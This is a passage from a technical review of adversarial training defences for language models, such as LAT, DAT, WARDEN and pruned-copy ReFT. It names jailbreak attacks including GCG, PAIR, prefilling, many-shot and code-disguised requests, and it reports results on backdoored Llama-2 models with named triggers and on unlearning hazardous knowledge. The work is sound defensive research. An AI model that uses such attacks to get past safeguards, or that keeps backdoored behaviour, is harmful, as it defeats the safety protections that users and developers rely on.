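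In the table, "best of N" tries many randomly scrambled copies of a request, and "inpainting" uses prompts from the diffusion model. The figures are percentages, and the test set has 100 harmful requests.

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Best of N | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| | MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
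| | Generated prompts, no perturbation | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| | DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| | MixAT with GCG | 5 | 2 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| | DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

Removing the embedding perturbations (third row) left the model resistant to generated prompts but not to scrambled ones. CAT was vulnerable to generated prompts instead, and DAT resisted both kinds.

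Most of DAT's advantage is against inpainting, an attack that uses the same kind of generator that produced DAT's training data. Against the other attacks on Llama-3-8B, it did no better than MixAT overall. Hu and colleagues motivate the method with requests in the past tense and in other languages but test neither, so it is uncertain how far the gain extends to prompts from other sources. They also don't report training time. Generating the data alone requires 100,000 prompts, plus an answer from the target model and a judge's score for each.

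### Giving more weight to the hardest examples

CAT averages its adversarial loss evenly over each batch, so a few requests that still break the model may have little influence. WARDEN, from Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, leaves the embedding attack unchanged and replaces the average. For a batch of $B$ examples with losses $L_1,\dots,L_B$, it minimises

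$$\lambda c + (\lambda+\kappa)\log\left(\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\exp\frac{L_i}{\lambda+\kappa}\right)$$

The constant $c$ limits how far the weighting may depart from equal weights, and $\kappa$ keeps the calculation stable. Each example's weight in the gradient is proportional to $\exp(L_i/(\lambda+\kappa))$. If three examples have losses of 1, 1 and 3 and $\lambda+\kappa = 1$, the hardest example receives 79% of the weight. With $\lambda+\kappa = 10$, it receives 38%, close to an equal share. WARDEN either learns $\lambda$ together with the model's parameters or recomputes the best value for each batch.

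The table shows the variant with the lower success rate in each case. The rates are percentages, averaged over plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG.

| Model | Base method | Success rate: base → WARDEN | Harmless requests answered: base → WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 10.0 → 5.6 | 100 → 95 |
| Mistral-7B | CAPO | 44.1 → 20.6 | 97.5 → 95 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 7.5 → 3.9 | 90 → 100 |
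| Zephyr-7B | CAPO | 22.6 → 12.1 | 97.5 → 47.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 6.3 → 0.0 | 100 → 65 |
| Llama-3-8B | MixAT | 3.1 → 1.3 | 90 → 100 |

The strongest result is CAPO's on Mistral-7B, where the attack success rate fell by more than half and the model still answered almost all harmless requests. Two of the other reductions came with a large rise in refusals. The gains over CAT are small in absolute terms. On Mistral-7B, most of the improvement comes from GCG, which succeeded on 7 of 40 requests instead of 13.

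Differences between training runs can be just as large. Attacks succeeded an average of 1.3% of the time against the published CAT version of Llama-3-8B, but 6.3% of the time against the version that Zhang, Birrell and colleagues retrained. They say WARDEN requires computation comparable to the base methods, which is plausible because the extra calculation uses only one number per example, but they report no timings. They also did not test PAIR, the attack that CAT was least robust to in the original experiments.

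## Perturbing the internal layers of language models

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs a language model's activations after the embedding layer, usually in the residual stream, the running vector that a transformer keeps for each token and that every layer reads and adds to. LAT-trained models resist most of the automated jailbreaks that researchers have tried on them, including the rewritten requests that often defeat CAT. But in some independent tests, they also became much worse at following instructions or solving problems.

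### Covering failures that nobody has listed

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* reports an early test of LAT on language models. It used an untargeted adversary, which perturbs one layer's activations in whatever way most raises the loss on the correct answer. The aim was to remove failures that developers have not anticipated, such as trojans, which perturbing the activations might set off without their trigger.

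To test this idea, the researchers implanted eight trojans in each model and then fine-tuned it on clean data while perturbing either a hidden layer or the input. For text, they perturbed the input by changing its embeddings, so neither method trained on real adversarial text.

For the image classifier, the researchers plotted the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy that each method reached and compared the areas under the curves. LAT enlarged this area 68% more than training on perturbed pixels did, both for trojans triggered by a patch and for 18 types of attack not used in training. Its advantage was only 1.5% for trojans triggered by natural features. For a text classifier that recognises descriptions of injuries, the advantage was about 1%, both on trojans and on adversarial examples written by people.

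The results for text generation were mixed. The researchers taught Llama-2-7B-chat a mixture of desirable and undesirable text, along with eight trojans, each a keyword that triggers a nonsensical sentence. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 desirable examples while perturbing layer 4 of 32. With Anthropic's human-preference data, LAT removed the trojans better than embedding perturbations did. With BeaverTails, a set of harmless and harmful answers, LAT was better at making the model forget harmful text but worse at removing the trojans. In some runs, fine-tuning with either method, or with random perturbations, strengthened a trojan. The researchers measured only the model's loss on fixed texts and did not try jailbreaks.

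They also used the injury classifier to compare layers. To make the layers comparable, they limited each perturbation to a fixed proportion of the size of the activations. Most early layers worked well, and layer 3 of 24 worked best. They describe LAT as less predictable than training on perturbed inputs and harder to configure, partly because they know of no principled way to choose the size of the perturbation.

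### Steering the model towards a harmful answer

An untargeted attack can raise the loss on a refusal by making the model produce nonsense, which is useless to a jailbreaker. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) instead used a targeted adversary, which looks for perturbations that make a particular harmful answer more likely.

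Write $P_\delta(\hat y)$ and $P_\delta(y)$ for the probabilities that the perturbed model gives to the harmful answer $\hat y$ and the safe answer $y$. The attack minimises

$$-\log P_\delta(\hat y) - \log\big(1-P_\delta(y)\big)$$

The weight update minimises the same expression with the two answers exchanged:

$$-\log P_\delta(y) - \log\big(1-P_\delta(\hat y)\big)$$

Unlike the matching term in CAT's loss, the second term here needs no cut-off, because making an already unlikely harmful answer even less likely barely reduces the term. It is 2.30 when the harmful answer has a probability of 0.9, 0.11 when the probability is 0.1, and 0.01 when it is 0.01.

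The weight update also includes a loss on ordinary conversations, which the adversary does not perturb. For Llama-2-7B, Sheshadri and colleagues trained directly on these conversations. For Llama-3-8B, they penalised differences between the fine-tuned model's predictions and the original's, which generally preserved the model's abilities better.

They found that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one, and chose four roughly evenly spaced layers. To defend against jailbreaks, they used layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate limit on the perturbation's length at each layer. The adversary perturbs only the tokens of the request, because the attack aims for one answer and the weight update for another. For the training data, Mistral-7B generated requests similar to those in AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. Zephyr-7B wrote the harmful answers and Llama-2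 wrote the refusals.

### One training step

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, retrained LAT as a baseline and give concrete settings. One round of their training works as follows:

1. Take a batch of harmful requests, each with a harmful and a safe answer.
2. Run the model forward, adding a perturbation at the embedding layer and at layers 8, 16 and 24.
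3. Run backward to the perturbations, and move them in the direction that makes the harmful answer more likely and the safe answer less likely.
4. Shorten any perturbation that is longer than 6.0 to that length.
5. Repeat from the second point until 16 attack steps are complete.
6. Keep the perturbations fixed, and update the model's LoRA adapters four times to favour the safe answer.

A round takes 20 full passes, 16 for the attack and 4 for the weight updates. That is 5 passes per weight update, compared with 17 if every update had its own attack. The drawback is that only the first of the four updates uses an attack computed for the current weights.

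The limit of 6.0 may have had little effect. The attack's learning rate was 0.001, so 16 plain gradient steps from zero can reach a length of 6.0 only if the gradients average at least 375 in length. With smaller gradients, the learning rate determines the strength of the attack.

### Where LAT saves computation

As with CAT, most of the saving comes from avoiding the search for tokens.

Perturbing a single late layer can also save compute, because the earlier layers run only once per attack. In a model with 32 layers that each take the same amount of compute, an attack on the output of layer 24 runs only a quarter of the network at each step.

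In practice, this saving is small or absent. An attack on layer 4, as in the first experiments with Llama-2, still runs seven eighths of the network. When the adversary perturbs several layers, the earliest one determines the saving. Assogba and colleagues include the embedding layer, so each of their attack steps runs the whole network. Attacking late layers saves the most computation, but attacking early layers gave the best robustness in the comparison on the injury classifier.

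### Robustness to jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to two existing methods, refusal training and embedding perturbations like those in CAT. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B as percentages. In prefilling, the attacker supplies the start of the model's answer. AutoPrompt is an older token search, and the many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples and adds a GCG suffix. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

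| Training | Plain request | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.6 | 8.9 | 48.8 | 15.1 | 19.7 | 16.5 | 63.8 |
| Refusal training | 0.0 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 63.9 |
| Refusal training, embedding perturbations and LAT | 0.0 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 61.3 |

LAT's training data contained only plain requests, so every attack in the table except the first was new to the model. The requests used in the attacks were less new, because the training requests came from prompts based on a public list.

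Sheshadri and colleagues also ran R2D2 on Llama-2-7B. It took 6,558 times as many passes as refusal training, while refusal training combined with LAT took 9 times as many. R2D2 therefore used more than 700 times as many passes as the LAT combination, and about 36 times as many GPU-hours. The LAT model did as well as R2D2 or better on all but one measure, even though R2D2 trains on GCG attacks. The LAT model also answered 96.2% of harmless requests, compared with 93.8% for R2D2 and 97.6% for the original model.

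It is less clear how much the internal layers contribute. On Llama-2, embedding perturbations alone cut the success rate of PAIR to 3.0%, prefilling to 4.3% and GCG to 1.9%, so LAT had little left to improve. The Llama-3 experiment has no model trained with embedding perturbations alone, so its gains could come from either the embedding perturbations or LAT.

On Llama-3, untargeted LAT made the model about as robust as targeted LAT did, or slightly less so, under most attacks, but much less robust to GCG and prefilling. It harmed general ability less than targeted LAT did.

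These success rates depend heavily on the judge. The table uses the StrongREJECT grader, which relies on GPT-4o. When Sheshadri and colleagues used the HarmBench grader instead, PAIR's success rate against the original Llama-3 rose from 8.9% to 54.0%, though the ranking of the training methods stayed similar. Even the StrongREJECT figures may be too high, since a manual check suggested that, in some cases, most of the answers it marked as harmful were not.

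### Backdoors and unwanted knowledge

A backdoor is a harder test of the original aim, because the developer does not know the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues took five Llama-2 models from a public competition, each of which gives harmful answers when a secret phrase appears. They fine-tuned the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another, with and without LAT at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. The table gives the average reward model score for four of the five backdoors when the trigger is present. Higher scores are safer.

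| Trigger | Original | DPO | DPO with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

DPO alone left most of the harmful behaviour in place, and in the fifth model it strengthened the backdoor. LAT removed much more of it without using the triggers in training, but the triggers still had some effect. The LAT model scored 0.0 with ILoveAppleJuice in the prompt and 3.9 without it. Training on rough reconstructions of the triggers raised the scores of the four models in the table by another 0.5 to 1.1 points.

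The experiment supports using LAT against "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a hidden condition is met, when the developer has examples of the general kind of harm that the backdoor causes. The adversary did not need the trigger, but a developer may not know the kind of harm either, so the evidence is narrower than Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that LAT solves the problem. LAT usually lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general ability, by less than one percentage point, although one model that trained on reconstructed triggers lost 2.3 points.

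Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a model rather than block an answer. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-2 to unlearn the Harry Potter books and measured how much knowledge of them remained in its answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding LAT lowered the score from 11.6 to 3.9 when the prompt included a summary of the books, and from 6.6 to 3.4 with a jailbreak prompt. MMLU accuracy also dropped, from 45.6% to 43.9%.

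They then tried to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B. They trained the model on documents but tested it with multiple-choice questions. One method, gradient ascent, makes the unwanted text less likely. On its own, it reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 62.5% to 37.4%. With LAT, accuracy fell to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Anyone who can fine-tune these models can still recover most of that knowledge, though LAT makes it harder. Sheshadri and colleagues retrained each model on two of the forgotten passages, up to 20 times. Accuracy on biology rose to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it. Averaged over two unlearning methods and both subjects, this retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model without LAT and 59.9% with it.

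### What later tests found about general ability

Assogba and colleagues tested their LAT models on twelve attacks, six that wrap a request in a fixed template and six that rewrite it. LAT's training included none of them. The table gives safety, defined as 100 minus the average StrongREJECT score, and three measures of ability. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and fluency is a language model's rating of how well the answers are written.

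| Model | Safety: original → LAT | IFEval: original → LAT | Fluency: original → LAT | MMLU: original → LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 100.0 → 95.2 | 56.8 → 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 100.0 → 86.1 | 72.3 → 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 99.8 → 31.6 | 68.2 → 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 99.8 → 100.0 | 74.3 → 72.7 |

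The safest models lost the most ability. Part of Llama's near-perfect safety may be a side effect of this loss, since incoherent answers to harmful requests are useless to an attacker. Qwen kept almost all its abilities but gained much less safety.

These differences may reflect the training settings more than the models. Assogba and colleagues describe one radius and one learning rate for all four models, although the scale of the activations can differ between models. Their stated training objective also has no term for ordinary conversations. They say they followed the original procedure, so they may have included one, but leaving it out would explain much of the loss.

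The paper's own defence uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. While the model is running, the defence shifts the features that jailbreaks change, so the developer can adjust its strength. When no measure of ability was allowed to fall by more than ten points, its safety score was between 63.3 and 74.1, below LAT's on every model. LAT also had higher average ability on Qwen, at 83.1 compared with 79.5, but the autoencoder method preserved far more ability on the other three models.

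Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they compared LAT with CAT in *Latent Personality Alignment*. The table gives percentages for two automated attacks that keep revising their prompts (PAIR and TAP) and for two tests of ability. "Harmless requests answered" uses a set from HarmBench, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Training | PAIR | TAP | Harmless requests answered | GSM8K |
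|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 25 | 26 | 99 | 75.4 |
| | CAT | 26 | 19 | 92 | 67.7 |
| | LAT | 2 | 6 | 92 | 45.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | Original | 15 | 21 | 78 | 24.4 |
| | CAT | 37 | 34 | 67 | 22.4 |
| | LAT | 0 | 1 | 13 | 7.7 |

LAT was much more robust than CAT to rewritten requests, which neither method trains on. This could be due to perturbing the internal layers or to the training data, which also differed. According to Le and colleagues, LAT used 4,500 harmful examples and 150,000 harmless ones, while CAT used 500 and 200,000.

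The Llama-2 result conflicts with the original paper, where the LAT model answered 96.2% of harmless requests. A different set of requests could explain some of the gap, but the two papers' scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, also differ. Le and colleagues measured a first-turn score of 0.238 for the LAT model, while Sheshadri and colleagues measured 0.586 on a single-turn version of the test. A faulty training run or a different prompt format could be responsible. The Llama-3 results are easier to trust because both papers report 61.3% on MMLU for that model.

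On Llama-3, accuracy fell by only about two points on MMLU but by almost thirty on GSM8K. Gemma-2-9B lost less than two points on MMLU and more than 55 on IFEval. Multiple-choice questions evidently don't detect much of the damage that LAT can do to the answers a model writes. Sheshadri and colleagues relied on MMLU for much of their evidence that side effects are small.

Le and colleagues keep the hidden perturbations but replace the training data with 66 statements about personality, such as "I choose words with care". The model learns to agree with the desirable statements and disagree with the others while under attack. On Llama-3, this kept accuracy on GSM8K at 73.7% and reduced PAIR's success rate to 3%, so hidden perturbations need not greatly reduce ability. On Llama-2, it preserved ability but barely improved robustness, with GCG succeeding 34% of the time, compared with 40% for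 the original model. They also report fewer failures on collections of harmful requests that their method had not used, but they did not run LAT on those collections.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from automated attacks and fixed templates. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to break their Llama-3 model by hand. They found it relatively difficult but succeeded with some prompts, and they don't report a success rate. None of these papers measures how often people can elicit a harmful answer over several turns of conversation.

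### Training without a chosen answer

Targeted LAT needs a harmful answer for every request, and those answers tend to look alike. Real jailbreaks can also draw out harmful content as computer code, as role-play or in another language. In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that LAT leaves models exposed to such attacks because its adversary elicits only one kind of failure.

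Their adversary learns many perturbations at once and uses no answers at all. Each is a direction $v_k$ of length 1, which the attack scales and adds to every token's activations at an early layer. The attack then measures how far this moves the activations at a later layer, averaged over a batch of harmful requests. If $c_k$ is the average shift that direction $k$ causes, the attack maximises

$$\|C\|_*, \qquad C = [c_1,\dots,c_K]$$

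This is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, and it is large when the shifts are long and different from one another. Two identical shifts of length 3 have a nuclear norm of about 4.2, while two shifts of that length at right angles have a nuclear norm of 6. Averaging over requests also favours directions that have the same effect on every request, because shifts that point different ways cancel out. Chen and colleagues then train the model to refuse harmful requests under all the directions and to keep its original predictions on harmless requests.

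They compared this method with targeted LAT on seven attacks that neither method used in training. The table shows StrongREJECT scores for four of these attacks, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer. CodeChameleon disguises requests as programming tasks. The last column is the percentage of questions wrongly refused in OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that sound harmful.

| Model | Training | GCG | TAP | Multilingual | CodeChameleon | Wrongly refused |
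|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 49.9 | 34.3 | 15.8 | 23.3 | 5.6 |
| | Targeted LAT | 6.9 | 17.7 | 6.4 | 19.9 | 21.5 |
| | Target-free LAT | 1.3 | 11.6 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 29.8 | 21.2 | 10.0 | 22.3 | 10.0 |
| | Targeted LAT | 4.5 | 7.8 | 4.2 | 19.2 | 38.4 |
| | Target-free LAT | 2.2 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 8.3 | 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 63.3 | 65.5 | 34.5 | 25.9 | 1.2 |
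| | Targeted LAT | 9.7 | 19.3 | 11.3 | 22.8 | 4.7 |
| | Target-free LAT | 3.2 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 8.9 | 4.2 |

Targeted LAT transferred well to other languages but hardly at all to requests disguised as code. DAT, which trains on generated prompts, did about as badly on the disguised requests, with scores between 19.0 and 21.4. Target-free LAT reduced the scores to between 6.3 and 8.9. This fits the argument about narrow training, since Chen and colleagues found that some of the learned directions made the model answer in code. Targeted LAT also damaged general ability less in these runs than in the other independent tests. On Llama-3, the average over three benchmarks, including GSM8K, fell only from 63.9% to 61.9%.

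The targeted LAT baseline may have been weaker than the original method, because Chen and colleagues describe it as adding one vector at one layer, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers. The comparison of refusals may also be uneven. Training for target-free LAT used 1,000 borderline questions from OR-Bench, separate from the test questions, and it is unclear whether training for the baseline did too.

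Chen and colleagues tested the role of diversity more directly on Qwen. Training with the 64 most dissimilar directions made the model about as robust as training with all 512, and both worked better than training with a single targeted direction. They conclude that diversity matters more than the number of directions. Their result suggests that 64 directions are enough, but going from 1 to 64 also changed the directions' diversity and whether they were targeted. Training with 64 similar directions would show whether diversity helps.

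## Computing the hidden attack on a pruned copy of the model

He and colleagues estimate that the inner attack takes about two thirds of LAT's computation. To reduce this, they compute the perturbation on a smaller, pruned copy of the model and then train the full model to withstand it. They also train a small correction to the activations instead of updating all the weights. Together, these changes reduce the estimated computation per training step by an average of 29.6% compared with LAT, but the resulting models were less robust than LAT's on the main task.

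All the evidence for this method comes from He and colleagues' own experiments on language models used as classifiers, which assign each text to one of two classes. An attack succeeds if it turns a correct classification into a wrong one. The experiments did not include chatbots or jailbreaks.

### Choosing which neurons to remove

Each transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. The MLP blocks contain about two thirds of the model's parameters. Each MLP block expands a token's vector into a longer list of activations, called neurons, and then compresses that list back to the vector's original size, so a developer can remove individual neurons without changing the rest of the architecture.

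He and colleagues score neuron $j$ in layer $l$ by multiplying its activation $a$ by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation:

$$s_{l,j} = \sum_{(x,y)}\sum_t \left| a_{t,j}^{(l)}(x)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_{t,j}^{(l)}} \right|$$

The sums run over the tokens $t$ of a small sample of clean training texts. Each product estimates how much the loss would change if the neuron were switched off. For example, take four neurons and a single token:

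| Neuron | Activation | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.1 | 4 | 0.40 |
| C | 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Pruning the lowest-scoring quarter removes C, which has the largest activation but hardly affects the loss. A rule based on activation alone would instead remove B, whose score is 13 times C's.

Training then runs as follows:

1. Score all the MLP neurons and remove the lowest 25% across the whole model to make the copy.
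2. For each batch, run the full model to get the activations at the attack layer.
3. Find a perturbation of the final 20 tokens' activations with eight PGD steps on the copy.
4. Add the perturbation to the full model's activations, and compute the loss with and without it.
5. Update the correction to reduce the sum of the two losses.

The model's original weights stay frozen, so the same pruned copy can be used throughout training, as long as it includes the current version of the correction.

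### What the theorem guarantees

He and colleagues prove a limit on how much pruning weakens the attack. For each PGD step, they compare how much the full model's loss increases when the step follows the full model's direction and when it follows the pruned copy's direction. The copy's total shortfall over all steps is at most a constant times the step size times the sum of the omitted mass at each step, plus a remainder that becomes negligible for small steps. The omitted mass is the square root of the sum of the removed neurons' squared scores. In the example, the omitted mass is 0.03 when C is removed and has a root-mean-square value of 0.735 when a neuron is removed at random.

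The theorem supports removing low-scoring neurons, but its assumptions are strong. The constant grows as the smallest activation among the removed neurons shrinks, and neurons often score low because their activations are close to zero. Removing such neurons makes the limit very loose. The proof also leaves out how the missing neurons change the activations of later layers, and it covers pruning in only one layer. Experiments therefore have to show whether the copy's perturbations work on the full model.

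### Correcting a window of final tokens

The correction uses an existing technique called representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which changes a token's activation vector $h$ at one layer:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The rows of $R$ are $r$ perpendicular directions. ReFT replaces the components of $h$ along these directions with values computed by a learned linear function, $Wh+b$, and leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged. With $r = 64$, training adjusts about half a million parameters, equal to 0.0066% of Llama-3.1-8B's parameter count.

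These classifiers predict from the last token, but correcting only that token is not enough, because attention in the next layer brings in information from earlier tokens, including attacked ones that the correction did not cover. On Pythia-1.4B, extending the correction from the last token to the last 20 reduced GCG's success rate from 0.61 to 0.26 without lowering clean accuracy. A correction near the end of the network worked much worse than one in an early or middle layer. He and colleagues suggest that by the later layers the perturbation has spread too far for a small correction to remove.

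GCG's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B also fell as the number of directions increased, from 0.94 with 4 directions to 0.87 with 16, 0.56 with 32 and 0.15 with 64. It was still falling steeply at 64, the largest number tested, so using more directions might recover some of the robustness lost relative to LAT.

### Results on film reviews

The main task is to classify film reviews from the IMDB dataset as positive or negative. The test attacks, GCG and RandomToken, add ten tokens to the end of each of 100 reviews. RandomToken tries up to 500 random suffixes. The table gives success rates as fractions and computation in units of $10^{12}$ floating-point operations (FLOPs) per training step on a 512-token example.

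| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | RandomToken | GCG | FLOPs per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No defence | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 | – |
| | R2D2 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 3,750.4 |
| | LAT | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 167.0 |
| | CAT | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 184.5 |
| | Pruned copy and ReFT | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 139.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | No defence | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | – |
| | R2D2 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 331.2 |
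| | LAT | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 66.4 |
| | CAT | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 75.9 |
| | Pruned copy and ReFT | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 39.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | No defence | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.97 | – |
| | R2D2 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 161.7 |
| | LAT | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 28.6 |
| | CAT | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 32.2 |
| | Pruned copy and ReFT | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 19.6 |

LAT was the most robust to GCG on all three models. The new method needed the least computation, but GCG succeeded against it more than twice as often as against LAT. On Qwen, the new method resisted GCG better than CAT did, but random suffixes succeeded against it on 38% of the reviews, compared with 3% for CAT.

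Random search beat GCG there, which is a warning sign because an attack guided by gradients should normally be stronger. He et al. suggest that random suffixes exploit a tendency to call negative reviews positive. GCG may also have stopped too early, since it ran for only ten rounds of 128 candidates each. A longer attack would probably succeed more often and could change the ranking.

The comparison between the older methods is also somewhat uneven. He and colleagues chose LAT's layer and radius from a sweep and let it perturb only the final 20 tokens, near where the test attacks add tokens. They describe only one radius for CAT. They trained R2D2 for only four to seven rounds and say more rounds might improve it. But R2D2 apparently trained on attacks against the same small set of reviews used for testing, which would favour it.

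### Where the saving comes from

Under He and colleagues' compute formula, most of the saving comes from ReFT and the choice of layers rather than from pruning. On Pythia, LAT needs 28.6 units per step, the new method without pruning would need about 23.1, and pruning reduces this to 19.6. Pruning therefore accounts for about 40% of the saving on Pythia and, by the same calculation, about 27% on Qwen. Some of the rest on Qwen comes from attacking layer 18 instead of layer 8, which shortens the backward pass.

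The Llama result may not involve pruning. The formula gives 139.7 units of compute for the full model and about 118 with a quarter of the neurons removed, while the reported figure is 139.8. Either the reported figure is too high or the attack ran on the full model. If it ran on the full model, the success rate of 0.15 is not evidence about pruned copies.

Storing the activations at the point where the perturbation enters would be a simpler way to save computation. The layers before that point need to run only once per batch, but the formula counts a forward pass through all the layers for every attack step. On Qwen, the perturbation enters about halfway through the network, so storing the activations would reduce the computation to about 33 units without pruning, less than the 39.2 reported with pruning. LAT could save computation in the same way.

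On Pythia, a training step took 31.8% less time than with LAT, as the formula predicts, but on Qwen it took only 12.7% less, where the formula predicts 41%. He and colleagues attribute the gap to fixed overhead, such as moving data in memory. The memory saving was larger, with peak use falling from 25.4 to 11.0 GB on Pythia and from 56.4 to 14.8 GB on Qwen. This is probably largely because training no longer stores gradients and optimiser data for every weight.

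### How much of the model the attack needs

He et al. varied the share of neurons removed from Pythia-1.4B. The table shows GCG's success rate against the full model after training on film reviews and on EnronSpam, a spam-detection task.

| MLP neurons removed | IMDB | EnronSpam |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 75% | 0.95 | – |

He and colleagues report that removing 25% of the neurons on IMDB reduced FLOPs to 0.804 of the unpruned model's, although their formula gives about 0.85. GCG's success rate rose from 0.26 to 0.33, a difference of seven reviews that could be due to chance. On EnronSpam, pruning made the model more robust, perhaps because it removed neurons irrelevant to the task. Removing half the neurons eliminated most of the protection on both tasks.

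The choice of neurons mattered more than their number. When He and colleagues removed a random 25% of the neurons, GCG succeeded on 95% of the IMDB reviews, almost as often as without a defence. Choosing neurons by how much their activation differs between the two classes did no better, and GCG succeeded on 97%.

The activation-gradient score kept most neurons in the early and middle layers and removed more from the late ones, while the class-difference rule kept more late neurons. He et al. conclude that early and middle layers matter most for finding perturbations that transfer to the full model. This evidence is indirect because the rules also choose different neurons within each layer.

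### Other tasks and attack positions

The new method was more robust than LAT on the two other tasks. On EnronSpam, GCG had a success rate of 0.08 against it and 0.29 against LAT. On PasswordMatch, an artificial task with inputs of only 12 to 20 tokens, the rates were 0.52 and 0.88, compared with 0.04 against R2D2. A ten-token suffix nearly doubles the length of some of these inputs, and neither form of hidden training prepared the model well for such a large change. LAT's poor results may also reflect its settings, which He and colleagues give only for IMDB.

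The tasks and the suffix attacks come from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), which also tested whether training on suffixes protects against tokens inserted elsewhere. He and colleagues ran a similar test on Pythia. Their defence reduced GCG's success rate from 0.58 to 0.34 when the tokens came 90% of the way through the review, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 when they came at the start. The suffix result in this test is 0.26, the same as for training without pruning, so the test probably did not use the pruned copy.

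### Comparison with YOPO and other reduced networks

YOPO and the pruned copy both approximate the later layers during the attack and train the full network on the result. In YOPO, Zhang and colleagues freeze a gradient that is correct at first but becomes outdated as the perturbation changes. The pruned copy recomputes its gradient at every step, but the missing neurons can distort it from the first step. YOPO also saves far more computation on each approximate step because it runs only the first layer, whereas removing a quarter of the MLP neurons saves about a sixth to a fifth of each attack step.

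An earlier paper on image classifiers, *Fast Propagation is Better* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023), computes a one-step attack on a subnetwork that skips randomly chosen blocks of layers and changes with every batch. Early blocks are more likely to be kept than late ones, and the subnetwork can grow during training. The paper describes the weight update as also using the subnetwork, but its algorithm listing uses the full model.

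Their ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 reached 44.84% accuracy under AutoAttack after 45 minutes of training, compared with 40.38% after 118 minutes for YOPO-5-3. Much of the time difference comes from using a one-step attack. FGSM-RS, which uses a one-step attack on the full network, took 51 minutes, so skipping blocks reduced training time by only 12%. Skipping blocks helped robustness more than speed, since FGSM-RS ended training with 0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

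Random selection worked for Jia and colleagues but failed for He and colleagues. One possible reason is that the image classifier trained with constantly changing subnetworks, while the language model's pruned copy stayed fixed and its remaining weights never adapted to the missing neurons. The image results give only limited evidence that early layers are important. With a subnetwork that grew during training, increasing how often early blocks were kept raised accuracy under AutoAttack by just 0.6 points.

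Random removal also caused problems in *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers* (2022), which removes image patches instead of parts of the network. Dropping patches at random made training faster but the model less robust, so the method uses attention to decide which patches to drop.

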